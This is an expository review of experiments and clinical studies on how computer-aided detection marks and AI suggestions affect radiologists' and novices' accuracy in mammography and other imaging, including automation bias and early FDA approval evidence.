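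Several explanations could reconcile the two results. Participants may have skipped the least promising parts of each image, or made up for a less thorough first search when they looked again with the marks displayed. The loss may also have been too small for the experiment to detect, so a non-significant difference does not show that the first search was as good as an unaided one.

Many researchers measure the benefit of CAD by comparing what a reader reports before she sees the marks with what she reports afterwards. If she searches less thoroughly because she knows the marks will follow, her first report is a poor measure of what she would have found alone. The comparison may then credit the software with some cancers that she would have found anyway. Du-Crow and colleagues recommend that studies of CAD's benefit take this into account.

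### How much reliance is too much?

If marks mislead people mainly by capturing their attention, a message beside the image should do less harm. Patterson and Kunar tested this in *The message matters* (2024), with 152 participants in four experiments. Each participant judged 300 mammograms, 30 of which had a cancer pasted in. A message recommending recall appeared beside 20 of the 30 images with cancer and 90 of the 270 without. Participants knew the messages would sometimes be wrong but not how often.

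Participants still followed the software, missing more cancers when its message did not recommend recall and raising more false alarms when it did. Nothing on the image drew their attention to a particular spot, so attention capture cannot fully explain these errors.

Patterson and Kunar call this difference an over-reliance effect, but some of it would be present even in an ideal reader. Among images with a recall message, 20 of 110 contained cancer, or 18%. Among the others, the figure was 10 of 190, or 5%. A sensible reader should demand less evidence in the first group than in the second. Suppose that a reader with a d′ of 2.12, as in the earlier 10,000-woman example, always chose the threshold that made her total number of errors as small as possible. Signal detection theory predicts the following results:

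| | Chance of cancer | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without software | 10% | 49% | 1.8% |
| Recall message | 18% | 36% | 3.8% |
| No recall message | 5% | 62% | 0.8% |

This reader misses far more cancers when the software does not recommend recall than when it does, and more than she would have missed alone. Overall, though, the software reduces her misses from an average of 14.7 to 13.5 out of 30 cancers, with about five false alarms either way. Real readers should use a more lenient threshold, since a missed cancer is worse than a false recall, but the recommendation should shift their threshold in the same direction.

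A gap between the two miss rates therefore does not prove that people trust the software too much. They trust it too much if the gap is larger than the software's accuracy justifies, or if they search less and become worse at telling images with cancer from images without it. In Patterson and Kunar's signal detection analysis, the threshold for reporting cancer differed strongly between images with and without a recall message, but average d′, which measures the ability to tell the two kinds of image apart, did not differ significantly. Participants seem to have become more or less willing to report cancer, rather than less able to see it. None of the four experiments included readings without the software, so they cannot show how many cancers the same participants would have missed alone.

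### Changing the message

Patterson and Kunar also varied the message, which was either "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely". The remaining images had no message beside them in two of the experiments, and a message that cancer was absent or not likely in the other two.

Participants missed more cancers when every image carried a message. Being told that there is no cancer seems to reassure people more than seeing no message, even though both convey the same recommendation. Participants missed the fewest cancers when "Cancer Present" appeared only beside suspicious images, and this version caused no more false alarms than the others. Patterson and Kunar recommend testing it in clinics.

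The evidence on wording is weaker than the evidence on reassurance. Across the four experiments, miss rates did not differ significantly between "Present" and "Likely". The gap between images with and without a recall message was larger for "Present", although the best version used that word. In the experiment that showed "Cancer Likely" only beside suspicious images, participants missed more cancers with the message than without it. Patterson and Kunar could not explain this reversal, which affects the comparison that makes "Present" look better.

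### Changing when marks appear

Other experiments from the University of Warwick, where Kunar works, compared showing the marks at different times. In the first, participants judged 1,000 mammograms in each condition, including 100 with cancer. Sixty of these had a mark on the cancer, 20 had a mark on the wrong part of the breast, and 20 had no mark. Another 225 marks fell on mammograms without cancer. When participants could choose whether to see the marks, they chose to see them on only 34% of trials.

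In the second experiment, participants either saw marks from the start or searched first and then always saw them. Those who searched first missed fewer cancers and raised no more false alarms. Patterson and Kunar cite this result in support of the standard American procedure, which follows the same order. The result is compatible with the finding that people search less carefully when marks will follow, because a slightly less careful first search may still be better than one guided by marks from the start. Searching first also gave participants a second look at each image, which may account for part of the gain.

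### Warning people about the software

Telling people that the software is fallible can reduce over-reliance, as Patterson and Kunar report, but a mild warning was not enough. In another Warwick experiment, some participants read that marks were likely to make them miss a cancer if used incorrectly, while others read that marks greatly helped people find cancers. The two groups relied on the marks about equally. A stronger warning, with an instruction to ignore the marks, reduced both misses and false alarms when the marks were wrong. Participants still benefited from correct marks, perhaps because the marks drew their attention anyway.

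Half of the images in those tests contained a mass. When only 10% did, the strong warning still reduced false alarms but no longer reduced misses. That is discouraging for screening, where cancers are even rarer and a warning would mainly be meant to keep readers searching when the software marks nothing.

### Showing how suspicious the software is

Ordinary marks are binary. The software marks any spot that exceeds its cut-off, so a borderline spot gets the same mark as an obvious one. *Suspicious minds* (Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman, 2020) describes an alternative in which the mark's colour indicates how likely the spot is to be a target. Novices looking for patches of dots of a certain colour performed better with these graded marks than with binary ones.

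The advantage was small, and similar whether 50% or 10% of displays contained a target. It remained when the software graded only the spots above its cut-off, so a developer would not need to colour the whole image. But the simulated software had information that was statistically independent of what participants could see. Real software tends to miss some of the same cancers as the reader, so it has less to add, whatever form its marks take.

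Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman tested graded marks that appeared only on request, again with synthetic images and calcium specks. When participants clicked on a suspicious spot that the software had marked, they saw a coloured circle and a confidence value from 1 to 100. The software marked 90% of the targets and an average of two other places per image.

The marks did not improve detection. Sensitivity was 67.3% without CAD and 65.7% with it, with 0.26 and 0.22 false positives per image, respectively. Neither difference was significant. Participants typically accepted 93% of the true marks they asked to see and 71% of the false ones, and they were more likely to accept marks with high confidence values.

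Two features of the design help explain why this did not improve results. Participants had to suspect a spot before clicking on it, so marks on request could not help them with targets they had not noticed. The typical participant queried only 15 of the 36 marked targets. The experimenters had also based the confidence values of true marks on how often participants in an earlier study had found each target without help, so the most persuasive marks were on the easiest targets, where people needed them least. Real software could well do the same if the lesions most obvious to people are also the easiest for an algorithm to detect.

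### A score for the whole image

In a second experiment, Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman added a score from 1 to 10 for how likely each image was to contain a target. AI reading software often provides a similar score. Most images with a target scored 10, while the scores of images without one were spread evenly over the range.

Participants spent over 10% more time on images that scored above 5 than on the same images without a score, and over 5% less on those that scored below 4. Overall, they took about two seconds longer per image with scores. Sensitivity rose from 64.1% to 67.1%, but the change was not significant.

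False positives depended more clearly on the image's score. They increased by more than a third for images that scored above 7 and fell for most low scores. These errors arose mainly when participants queried a spot where the software had no mark. When there was a mark, its confidence value largely determined their decision, whatever the image's score. A high score without a mark indicates that something is probably wrong but not where, and participants apparently responded by accepting spots they would otherwise have dismissed.

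### How far the results apply to radiologists

Psychologists defend the use of novices by arguing that all people share the same basic mechanisms for visual search. The low-prevalence effect supports this argument, since researchers first demonstrated it in untrained participants and later found it in at least some medical readers. Using novices also makes it practical to test many ways of presenting marks before starting a clinical trial that takes years.

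But laboratory results do not always carry over to radiologists, as the experiments with on-demand marks show. Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman note that their findings contrast with earlier studies in which radiologists did improve with such marks, in one case from an AUC of 83% to 86%. One possible reason is expertise, because radiologists may be better than students at judging whether a given mark is correct. Another may be motivation, since no patient is harmed if a student misses a cluster of specks in an artificial image.

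The tasks are also simpler, because participants usually saw one image at a time, without a second view or an earlier examination for comparison. Sabo and Sarno extended this research to mock tomosynthesis images in *A Comparative Analysis of the Use of Computer-aided Detection Systems*, but most of the evidence comes from single still images.

The error rates the experimenters chose probably matter more. In the first Warwick experiment on timing, 245 marks were wrong and 60 were right, or about 4 wrong marks for every right one, compared with more than 550 in the screening example. These experiments may therefore exaggerate how readily radiologists would accept a mark.

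The experiments may also exaggerate how much readers lose when the software fails. The Warwick experimenters chose cancers that were clearly visible once a participant looked at them, and left some unmarked without regard to difficulty. In the British trial, readers without CAD already missed most of the cancers that the software had failed to mark, so readers had fewer correct findings to lose. On the other hand, the experimenters placed false marks at random, whereas real software puts them on tissue that resembles a lesion, where they are probably harder to dismiss.

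Only experiments with radiologists can determine the net effect of these differences. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, which examines how radiologists search chest X-rays with CAD, reports that few such experiments have measured eye movements. Accuracy studies can show whether wrong advice leads experts to make more errors, but without eye tracking they can seldom show whether the expert failed to look or looked and deferred to the machine.

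## Experiments with radiologists: what wrong advice does to expert readers

Experiments with professional readers suggest that radiologists, like students, follow the software's errors, though they might resist bad advice better. The size of the effect varies greatly between experiments, partly because researchers used very different cases and kinds of advice.

### A trial with no average effect

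The most closely studied data come from a British trial in which 50 readers examined 180 cases with and without CAD. In *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, Taylor, Champness and colleagues found no significant difference in sensitivity or specificity between the two conditions.

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) describes the trial. The readers were 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers trained to read mammograms and 5 breast clinicians. One purpose was to find out whether less qualified readers with CAD could replace a radiologist as second reader. Forty of the 60 cancers came from routine screening, and the other 20 were interval cancers that a panel of radiologists considered missed. Readers studied the films on a viewing roller and then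 consulted a paper copy, which carried the marks in the CAD condition. They chose between recall, no recall and two intermediate options for cases they wanted to discuss. Each reader read the same cases twice, in random order, at least a week apart.

An average effect near zero could mean that readers ignored the marks, or that the marks changed decisions in both directions. In about 28% of comparisons, the same reader made a different recall decision about the same case with CAD than without it, but this is weak evidence that the marks changed their decisions, because experts also change their minds when they see a case twice without any software.

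Alberdi and colleagues found a pattern in these changes among women without cancer. Readers who had been unsure about a case without CAD tended to move towards "no recall" when they used it, perhaps because the absence of marks reassured them. But regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusual result to be followed by a more ordinary one, could produce the same pattern. A reader who is unusually doubtful about a normal mammogram one day will probably be less so on another.

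### Gains on marked lesions, losses on unmarked ones

A recall decision does not show which spot on the image led to it. In *CAD in mammography* (2008), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore went back to the trial's paper forms, on which readers had drawn each suspicious area and rated it from 1 to 5. They focused on 45 cancers that at least one reader had failed to recall. An expert had identified 82 cancerous features on these mammograms, and the software had marked 48 of them.

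With CAD, readers were 2.0 percentage points more likely to rate a feature as suspicious if CAD had marked it correctly, and 3.7 points less likely if it had not. For the average reader, that is about one feature gained and 1.3 lost across the 45 cancers. The two changes almost cancel, which explains why Taylor and colleagues saw no average effect. The evidence is stronger for the loss, which was at least 1.2 points with 95% confidence, than for the gain, which may have been barely above zero.

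False marks influenced readers more than correct ones. A mark made readers 4.9 points more likely to rate a harmless area as suspicious, compared with 2.8 points for a cancerous one. Alberdi and colleagues think this is partly because CAD is meant to make readers examine more places, and readers will misjudge some of them. All the forms they analysed came from women with cancer, so the result does not show how many healthy women readers would have recalled because of false marks.

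The forms also showed that in about 13.5% of the recalls, the reader had missed the cancer and recalled the woman because of some other spot. There were 196 of these recalls with CAD and 196 without it, although only 78 involved the same reader and case both times. Sensitivity calculated from recall decisions counts all such recalls as successes. Further tests might have found the cancer, but the reader would have sent the next doctor to the wrong place. The percentage depends on how closely a reader's drawing had to match the expert's, and a single expert decided where the cancers were.

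### When the software misses most of the cancers

Alberdi and colleagues had run a much harsher test in 2004. They wanted to estimate how often readers miss a cancer that the software has also missed, but the trial by Taylor and colleagues contained only about 16 such cancers, so they assembled a new set of 60 cases, including 30 cancers. The software had failed on 20 of the 30, marking only the wrong places on 11 and nothing on 9. They did not tell readers that the software would perform worse than before, and they kept the number of correctly marked cancers close to that in the earlier sets to make the change harder to notice.

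Twenty readers from the original trial examined the new cases with CAD. They recalled an average of 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% with CAD in that trial. To find out whether the cases were unusually hard or the software had misled the readers, the researchers asked 19 other readers to examine the same cases without CAD. These readers recalled 68% of the cancers.

| Cancers | Number | Recalled with CAD | Recalled without CAD |
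|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Unmarked | 9 | 21% | 46% |

Readers with CAD recalled less than half as many of the unmarked cancers as readers without it. The cases were hard, since even the unaided readers did worse than is usual in practice, but that does not explain the gap. The difference between the groups was statistically significant for unmarked and wrongly marked cancers, but not for correctly marked ones.

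The study's main weakness is that readers were not randomly assigned to the two groups, because Alberdi and colleagues planned the unaided readings only after seeing the first results. Professional qualifications do not explain the gap, since the group with CAD included 12 radiologists and the other group only 6. But the readers with CAD also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers, by nine percentage points, even though the marks should have helped. If that reflects a general difference between the groups, about 4 of the 13 points on wrongly marked cancers and 16 of the 25 on unmarked ones still need another explanation.

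Readers with CAD may also have been stricter about recalling anyone. Their specificity was 90%, compared with 86% for the unaided readers, although this difference was not significant. Signal detection theory predicts that if the unaided readers had raised their recall thresholds enough to reach 90% specificity, their sensitivity would have fallen from 68% to about 60%. A stricter threshold could therefore account for about half of the 16-point gap in sensitivity. The other half would reflect poorer discrimination, due to the software or to a difference in skill between the groups. This calculation is rough because it treats each group as one average reader.

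Six experienced readers later reviewed the 30 cancers knowing where each one was. Based on their comments, the researchers classified six of the cancers as probably invisible on a mammogram. Among the other 24, average sensitivity was 61% with CAD and 73% without it. For the unmarked cancers in this group, it was 33% with CAD and 54% without it. Both differences remained significant.

It is less clear whether the readers trusted the software more than they should have. In each earlier set of 60 cases, the software had left one or two cancers and between 6 and 11 normal cases unmarked, so an unmarked case had an 8% to 25% chance of being a cancer. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers (33%). Readers who relied on what they had learned from the earlier sets would have been too easily reassured, through no fault of their own. Only ten readers filled in the questionnaire afterwards.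 Four of them thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found the marks more useful than in the original trial because fewer were distracting.

### The same readers with and without marks

In a 2006 study, Stephen Taplin and colleagues avoided the problem of unmatched groups by having 19 American radiologists read the same 341 mammograms twice, six months apart, once with CAD and once without. One third of the women remained free of cancer for two years, one third developed cancer within a year and one third developed it in the second year. *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer*, a news report in Patient Care, gives the main results.

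Without CAD, radiologists identified 63.2% of the cancers that appeared within a year, compared with 62% with it. When the software had marked the cancer, sensitivity was 82.7% without CAD and 83.1% with it. When the software had left a visible lesion unmarked, sensitivity fell from 37.4% without CAD to 30.1% with it. According to Patient Care, the effect of CAD differed by a statistically significant amount between marked and unmarked lesions, and the pattern was similar for cancers diagnosed in the second year. CAD slightly improved specificity, which again suggests that readers were reassured when they saw no marks.

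A loss of 7 points is much smaller than the 25 points in the experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, but it is better evidence that CAD was the cause, because the same radiologists found a fifth fewer of these cancers with the software than without it. Taplin suggested that they might have been deferring to the software, but they might equally have searched less.

If marks influence readers, better marks should lead to better readings. Zheng (2001), in *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments*, tested this by varying the quality of the marks while keeping the readers and images the same. Seven radiologists read 209 digitised mammograms without marks and with four different sets of marks. The software marked either 90% or 50% of the lesions, with either 0.5 or 2.0 false marks per image.

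The radiologists performed significantly better with the most accurate marks than without any. Their performance fell as the marks became less accurate, and they missed more lesions in unmarked areas. More false marks mainly harmed detection of masses, possibly because normal tissue can easily resemble a mass, which makes a false mark hard to dismiss. Missing marks mainly harmed detection of calcifications, possibly because readers can easily overlook tiny calcium specks that aren't marked.

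Zheng's lower false-mark rate was realistic, since the British study by Gilbert and colleagues had about 2.5 false marks per four-image examination, or 0.6 per image. But marking 90% of lesions at that rate is demanding, and the software in the trial by Taylor and colleagues marked only three quarters of the cancers. Zheng's experiment is still strong evidence of cause and effect, because the experimenters controlled the marks and all seven radiologists showed the same trend.

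### Did CAD harm the best readers most?

Averages can hide differences between readers as well as between cancers. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, returned to the data from the Taylor trial and gave each reader a score for discriminating ability without CAD:

discriminating ability = sensitivity + specificity − 1

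A reader who recalls women at random scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. Povyakalo and colleagues also measured the difficulty of each cancer by the share of readers who had missed it without CAD. They used regression to estimate the probability that a reader of a given ability would recall a cancer of a given difficulty, separately for readings with and without CAD. The difference between the two estimates gave the apparent effect of the software for each combination of ability and difficulty.

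The resulting plot suggested that CAD helped some readers and hindered others. Povyakalo and colleagues used it to divide the readers at an ability of 0.65 and the cancers at a difficulty of 0.5, then checked the actual decisions in each group. With CAD, the 44 less discriminating readers' sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). The six most discriminating readers' sensitivity on the 15 difficult cancers fell by 14.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7).

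The gain was less than one extra cancer found per reader, and the loss was about two cancers per reader. The second group had only six readers, so the estimate of the loss is based on few decisions. These six readers found difficult cancers in 36 of 89 unaided readings, so a drop of 14.5 percentage points means about 13 fewer detections.

These results are less certain than the confidence intervals suggest, because the researchers chose the dividing lines between groups after looking at a plot of the effect, and then measured the effect in the same data. Any random variation in the plot would have influenced where they drew the lines. With enough possible ways to divide readers and cancers, some group will seem to do worse with the software and another better, even if the software has no effect. Povyakalo and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory, and only new readers and new cases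 could confirm it. Taylor and colleagues had compared more and less able readers in the same trial and found no evidence that CAD affected them differently.

Regression to the mean is a further problem. Some of the six best readers probably owed part of their score to a lucky session without CAD, and would have done worse the next time whether or not they used the software. Less discriminating readers would likewise have tended to improve, with or without it. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this influenced their results much, because a reader's discriminating ability was not significantly correlated with sensitivity, but the p-value was 0.08, so this is weak reassurance. The 2008 analysis of individual lesions is more persuasive because it scored each reader's ability across both conditions, which reduces the bias. It also found that correct marks helped the less able readers, and that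 the best 10–20% missed more features of moderate difficulty. But it used the same trial, so it is not independent confirmation.

Good readers might lose more on difficult cancers because they find more of them without help. The six best readers found 40% of the difficult cancers without CAD, compared with 29% for the others, so they had more correct findings to give up after bad advice. A larger loss therefore does not mean that they trusted the software more.

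### Suggestions about the whole examination

Older CAD marked places on an image and left the reader to assess them. Newer programs may also suggest an assessment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of incorrect suggestions on 27 radiologists, who assigned mammograms to categories of BI-RADS, the standard American scale for reporting breast findings. The radiologists believed that an AI system had made the suggestions shown beside the images, but the experimenters had chosen them. All the suggestions were correct in a training set of 10 mammograms, and 12 were wrong in the following set of 40.

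| Readers | Right category when suggestion was correct | Right category when suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, did better than the others when the suggestion was wrong, but they still chose the right category less than half the time. This group had only five readers, compared with 11 in each of the others, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). More experienced readers were also less inclined to follow suggestions that were too high. On the researchers' measure of this bias, inexperienced readers averaged 4.0, moderately experienced readers 2.4 and very experienced readers 1.2.

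These differences compare readings made with correct advice and readings made with wrong advice, so they don't show how much either kind of advice changed accuracy from what it would have been with none. Suppose an inexperienced reader would choose the right category 70% of the time alone. Correct suggestions would then have raised her accuracy by 10 points, and wrong ones would have lowered it by 50. If she would be right only 50% of the time alone, correct suggestions would have raised her accuracy by about 30 points, and wrong ones would have lowered it by about as much. Only unaided readings of the same mammograms could distinguish these cases or show how hard the mammograms with wrong suggestions were.

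The results also do not show whether the suggestions did more harm than good overall. At the rates in the table, inexperienced readers would get about 62% of the 40 test cases right, and very experienced readers about 71%. Advice that is wrong in 30% of cases would still help a reader who is wrong more often than that without it. The gap in readers' accuracy between right and wrong suggestions therefore shows how strongly they responded to the advice, but not how much it harmed them. Choosing the wrong category also does not always mean making the wrong decision, because neighbouring categories can lead to the same next step.

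Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) removed one of these uncertainties in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* by comparing right and wrong advice on the same cases. They used a chatbot to write 15 fictional breast imaging reports, which two radiologists checked and corrected. Each report came in two versions, one with a risk estimate that agreed with the radiologists' opinion and one with an estimate that contradicted it. Twenty trainee radiologists each saw one randomly chosen version of every report.

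Trainees in their first three years recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when given a correct estimate and 45.3% when given a wrong one. For malignant cases, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Wrong estimates hardly affected trainees in their last two years, who had all completed a period of specialist training in breast imaging. They were right in 90.7% of cases with a correct estimate and 89.3% with a wrong one.

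This result is much more encouraging for trained readers than the one from Dratsch and colleagues, but the task was easier. The trainees worked from a written report of the findings, so they did not have to search an image or decide whether a faint shadow was real. The wrong estimates also differed from the correct ones by at least 33 percentage points. A trainee who knows the reporting rules could notice that a description of a typical cancer does not fit a low risk estimate. When the evidence is an ambiguous image, even a very experienced radiologist has less basis for rejecting a confident suggestion. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues had only ten trainees in each group and no unaided condition, so their experiment cannot show whether correct estimates helped either group.

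### Do radiologists understand the software's error rates?

To use advice well, a reader needs some idea of how often it is wrong. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022) asked 28 radiologists at two annual conferences to estimate the chance that a woman had cancer. The researchers showed them no mammogram and told them only how common cancer was in the group, how often the software detected it, how often it raised a false alarm and whether it had called the woman's mammogram positive or negative.

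The correct answer follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. If a positive result means that the software has flagged the examination, then

P(cancer | positive) = P(cancer) × hit rate / [P(cancer) × hit rate + P(no cancer) × false-alarm rate]

With a prevalence of 0.5%, a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a positive result means an 8.7% chance of cancer. If the false-alarm rate is 50%, the chance is about 1%. The radiologists' estimates were 30 percentage points too high on average. Prevalence had no significant effect on their estimates, although low prevalence is the main reason most positive results in screening are false.

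The radiologists took the false-alarm rate into account when the software reported cancer, but not when it reported none. The rate matters in both cases, even though a negative result cannot be a false alarm. If a program flags 95% of cancers and 95% of healthy women, a negative result leaves the chance of cancer at 0.5%. If it flags the same share of cancers but only 5% of healthy women, a negative result lowers the chance to 0.03%.

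The radiologists overestimated the risk of cancer even after a negative result, including when a hit rate of 100% meant that cancer was impossible. A reader who applied such estimates in practice would recall too many women, so these errors fit better with readers' willingness to accept false marks than with their tendency to miss unmarked cancers. The errors may also have little to do with how radiologists read images, because only three of the 28 specialised in mammography, and radiologists do not normally calculate a probability before deciding on recall. Branch and colleagues chose this artificial task to separate the understanding of error rates from the interpretation of the image.

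### When the advice is usually right

Experiments with many deliberate errors show how readers respond to errors, but they are weak evidence of the overall value of good software. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, used a real AI program and 112 consecutive diagnostic examinations. Ten trainees assessed each breast without AI, then reassessed it four weeks later with the program's output and their own earlier answer in front of them.

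The trainees changed the category in 216 of 2,230 readings (9.7%), moving it up 125 times and down 91 times. Among the breasts that two experts considered suspicious enough for a biopsy, the share that the trainees also placed in the suspicious categories rose from 72.0% to 82.3%. Agreement on the other breasts stayed stable. The standard was the experts' opinion, so these figures do not measure how many cancers the trainees found.

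The study had no second reading without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from looking again. The trainees also made their first assessment without expecting any help, and they kept it unless they decided to change it. Cîrlig and colleagues could therefore observe trainees abandoning a correct answer because the AI disagreed, but they could not observe trainees missing a lesion because they relied on the AI to find it, which is one of the main risks of using the software.

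### Chest X-rays and CT

Studies of other types of image can show whether these effects are specific to mammography. Toda, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use*, asked 12 doctors to check 200 chest X-rays for abnormalities; 60 of the X-rays had at least one. The group included radiologists, lung specialists, other physicians and junior residents. Each doctor first read the images alone, then revised their answers with the help of AI reading software.

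Performance improved from 0.746 to 0.810 on a measure similar to AUC that gives credit only when the reader marks the lesion in the right place. Doctors with less than six years of experience improved from 0.680 to 0.779. The improvement among more experienced doctors, from 0.811 to 0.841, was not significant. Similarly, in the British mammography trial, correct marks mainly helped the less able readers.

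The doctors and the software often missed the same lesions, as in mammography. The software detected 93% of the lesions that experts had rated as distinct but only 50% of the obscure ones. Without it, the 12 doctors missed lesions 219 times. The software had marked the lesion in 117 of these cases, and the doctors accepted the mark in 78. They accepted 74% of the marks on distinct lesions they had missed and 55% of those on obscure ones. Marks corrected about a third of all misses. In about another sixth, the doctor rejected a correct mark, which shows that readers can also trust software too little.

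The software missed 13 lesions, 12 of which at least one doctor found unaided. Toda and colleagues warn that doctors might overlook such lesions if the marks were visible from the start. Their experiment could not test this because every doctor recorded an unaided answer before seeing the marks. It therefore supports the claim that software helps readers who first complete an independent search, but it is not evidence against the losses in mammography. Konica Minolta, which helped develop the software, supported the study.

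Results for CT are less favourable. Branch and colleagues cite research in which CAD failed to improve the detection of colon cancer on CT colonography, a CT scan of the bowel, and mention a similar result for lung cancer. One explanation in this research is that radiologists misinterpreted the software's output, which could happen with any kind of image. The evidence that unmarked lesions become harder to find comes mostly from mammography.

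### From test sets to screening

All the mammography experiments on CAD marks used enriched test sets. Cancers made up a third of the cases in the Taylor trial, half of those in the 2004 experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, and 71% of those in Zheng's. Software errors were also overrepresented. The software had missed a cancer in one of every three cases that Alberdi and colleagues showed their readers, compared with one in every 667 examinations in the 10,000-woman screening example.

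Readings with and without CAD can still be compared despite this. Alberdi and colleagues point out that both of their groups saw the same cases, so the high proportion of cancers cannot by itself explain why one group did worse. It could still make the effect larger or smaller. Readers who expect many cancers may search harder, as in the low-prevalence experiments, and may trust the software less if they notice its frequent errors. The absence of marks might therefore reassure readers more in screening than in a test, unless they have learned from false marks to pay little attention to the software.

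Alberdi and colleagues cite a comparison in which mammographers' accuracy in a test correlated only weakly with their accuracy in practice. An experiment can show that wrong advice changes radiologists' decisions without showing how often this happens with real patients.

As in the 10,000-woman example, the balance of gains and losses also depends on how many cancers the software marks. In the study by Taplin and colleagues, radiologists gained 0.4 points on marked cancers and lost 7.3 points on unmarked ones. If these rates applied everywhere, the software would have to mark about 95% of cancers for the gains to offset the losses. The lesion-level results from the Taylor trial, a gain of 2.0 points and a loss of 3.7, imply a break-even point of about 65%. The software had correctly marked 59% of those lesions. Neither threshold is precise, because both depend on small gains that chance could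 easily have altered.

Long experience with CAD is harder to reproduce in an experiment than the mix of cases. The readers in the Taylor trial were new to CAD and learned about it from a training session and 180 test cases. Radiologists who use the software every day have years to become dependent on it or to learn which marks they can ignore.

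## Early clinical studies of CAD and why they looked favourable

American radiologists were already using CAD on patients when researchers ran most of these experiments. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the first system for mammograms, R2 Technology's M1000 ImageChecker, on 26 June 1998. The approval order in FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database describes software that marks regions after the radiologist's initial reading to reduce "observational oversights". According to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System*, studies had shown that radiologists detected almost 88% of cancers with the device and about 80% without it.

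### Payment and spread

Lehman and colleagues report that radiologists used CAD for less than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65, raised its payment for CAD. By 2008 radiologists used CAD for 74% of screening mammograms under Medicare.

The review by Masud and colleagues reports that CAD use in 2008 was higher in private offices (81%) than in hospitals (70%). Another analysis in the same review puts use at only 33.1% of Medicare patients for 2008–2009, so the exact level is uncertain. But telephone surveys found that about nine in ten digital mammography practices had CAD in 2008, 2011 and 2016.

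Medicare paid about $7 per examination for CAD, and many private insurers paid over $20. Lehman and colleagues put the total cost at more than $400 million a year. Insurers paid nothing extra for a second human reader, who also costs more than a program. Masud and colleagues describe a 2010 survey of 257 radiologists in which 74% thought double reading improved cancer detection and 55% thought CAD did. Yet more than three quarters used CAD for at least some screening mammograms, and 72% did not use double reading.

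### Counting missed cancers that the software marks

According to Alberdi and colleagues, the FDA's evidence included early work by Linda Warren Burhenne and co-workers. Their paper *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography* (2000) covered 1,083 cancers that screening had found at 13 facilities. For 427 of these cancers, the woman's previous screening mammogram was also available. The cancer was visible in retrospect on 286 of the earlier mammograms, and panels of radiologists who reviewed them blind judged that 115 had warranted recall. The software marked the cancer on 89 of the 115, or 77%.

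Warren Burhenne and colleagues then treated the 115 as misses and the 427 as successes, which gave the original radiologists a sensitivity of 427 / (427 + 115), or 79%. If all 89 correct marks had led to a recall, sensitivity would have been 516 / 542, or 95%. They concluded that CAD could have cut the false-negative rate by 77% without raising the recall rate.

R2 used similar figures to sell the product. In AuntMinnie's *R2 Technology hits million mark* (2001), the company said that for every 100,000 cancers found by screening, CAD could lead to early detection of up to 20,500 more, which is close to 89 in 427. In February 2002 the FDA approved a change in the claim, according to beudamed's copy of an FDA record, *P970058 S012*. The new wording replaced 30,500 additional cancers per 100,000 with earlier detection of up to 23.4% (95% confidence interval 19.4% to 27.4%) among women with a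 mammogram 9–24 months earlier. A count of 100 in 427 would give exactly this percentage and margin, so the new claim probably came from the same set of mammograms.

These calculations assume that a radiologist will recall the woman whenever the software marks her cancer. But about half of misses are errors of judgement rather than of search, and in screening the radiologist sees hundreds of false marks for every correct one. Researchers who ran CAD on diagnostic mammograms, which doctors order to investigate a suspected problem, acknowledged in AuntMinnie's *CAD may unmask unsuspected cancers in diagnostic mammo* that they "have no proof" that a radiologist would act on one of the marks.

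The reviewers' standard for recall may also have differed from a clinic's. *Improvement in sensitivity of screening mammography with computer-aided detection* (2003) used the same approach. Three radiologists reviewed 377 mammograms that other readers had interpreted as normal or benign 9–24 months before a cancer diagnosis. They recommended further tests in 313 cases (83%), but the suspicious area matched the later cancer in only 177 of these and was different in the other 136. Reviewers this willing to recall will classify more cancers as missed than radiologists who recall about one woman in ten.

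The second assumption is that radiologists will still find everything they found without CAD. If they acted on only a third of the 89 correct marks, they would find about 30 more cancers. But if they also searched less carefully and missed 7% of the 427 cancers they found without CAD, they would lose about 30, and the software would have no net benefit. A study of old mammograms cannot detect such losses, because it adds the marks to readings that radiologists made without expecting CAD marks.

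Warren Burhenne and colleagues measured the recall rates of 14 radiologists in clinics before and after they started using CAD. The rates were 8.3% before and 7.6% after, with no significant increase. This is reassuring about false alarms, but recall would also not have risen if the radiologists had ignored nearly all the marks, and in that case CAD would not have helped them find the 89 cancers either.

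### Recording a decision before and after the marks

A sequential study tests whether radiologists act on CAD marks. The radiologist reads a mammogram and records a decision, then looks at the marks and may add a recall. Lehman and colleagues list five such clinical studies from 2001 to 2007, including *Screening mammograms* by Morton, Whaley and colleagues, which covered 21,349 examinations.

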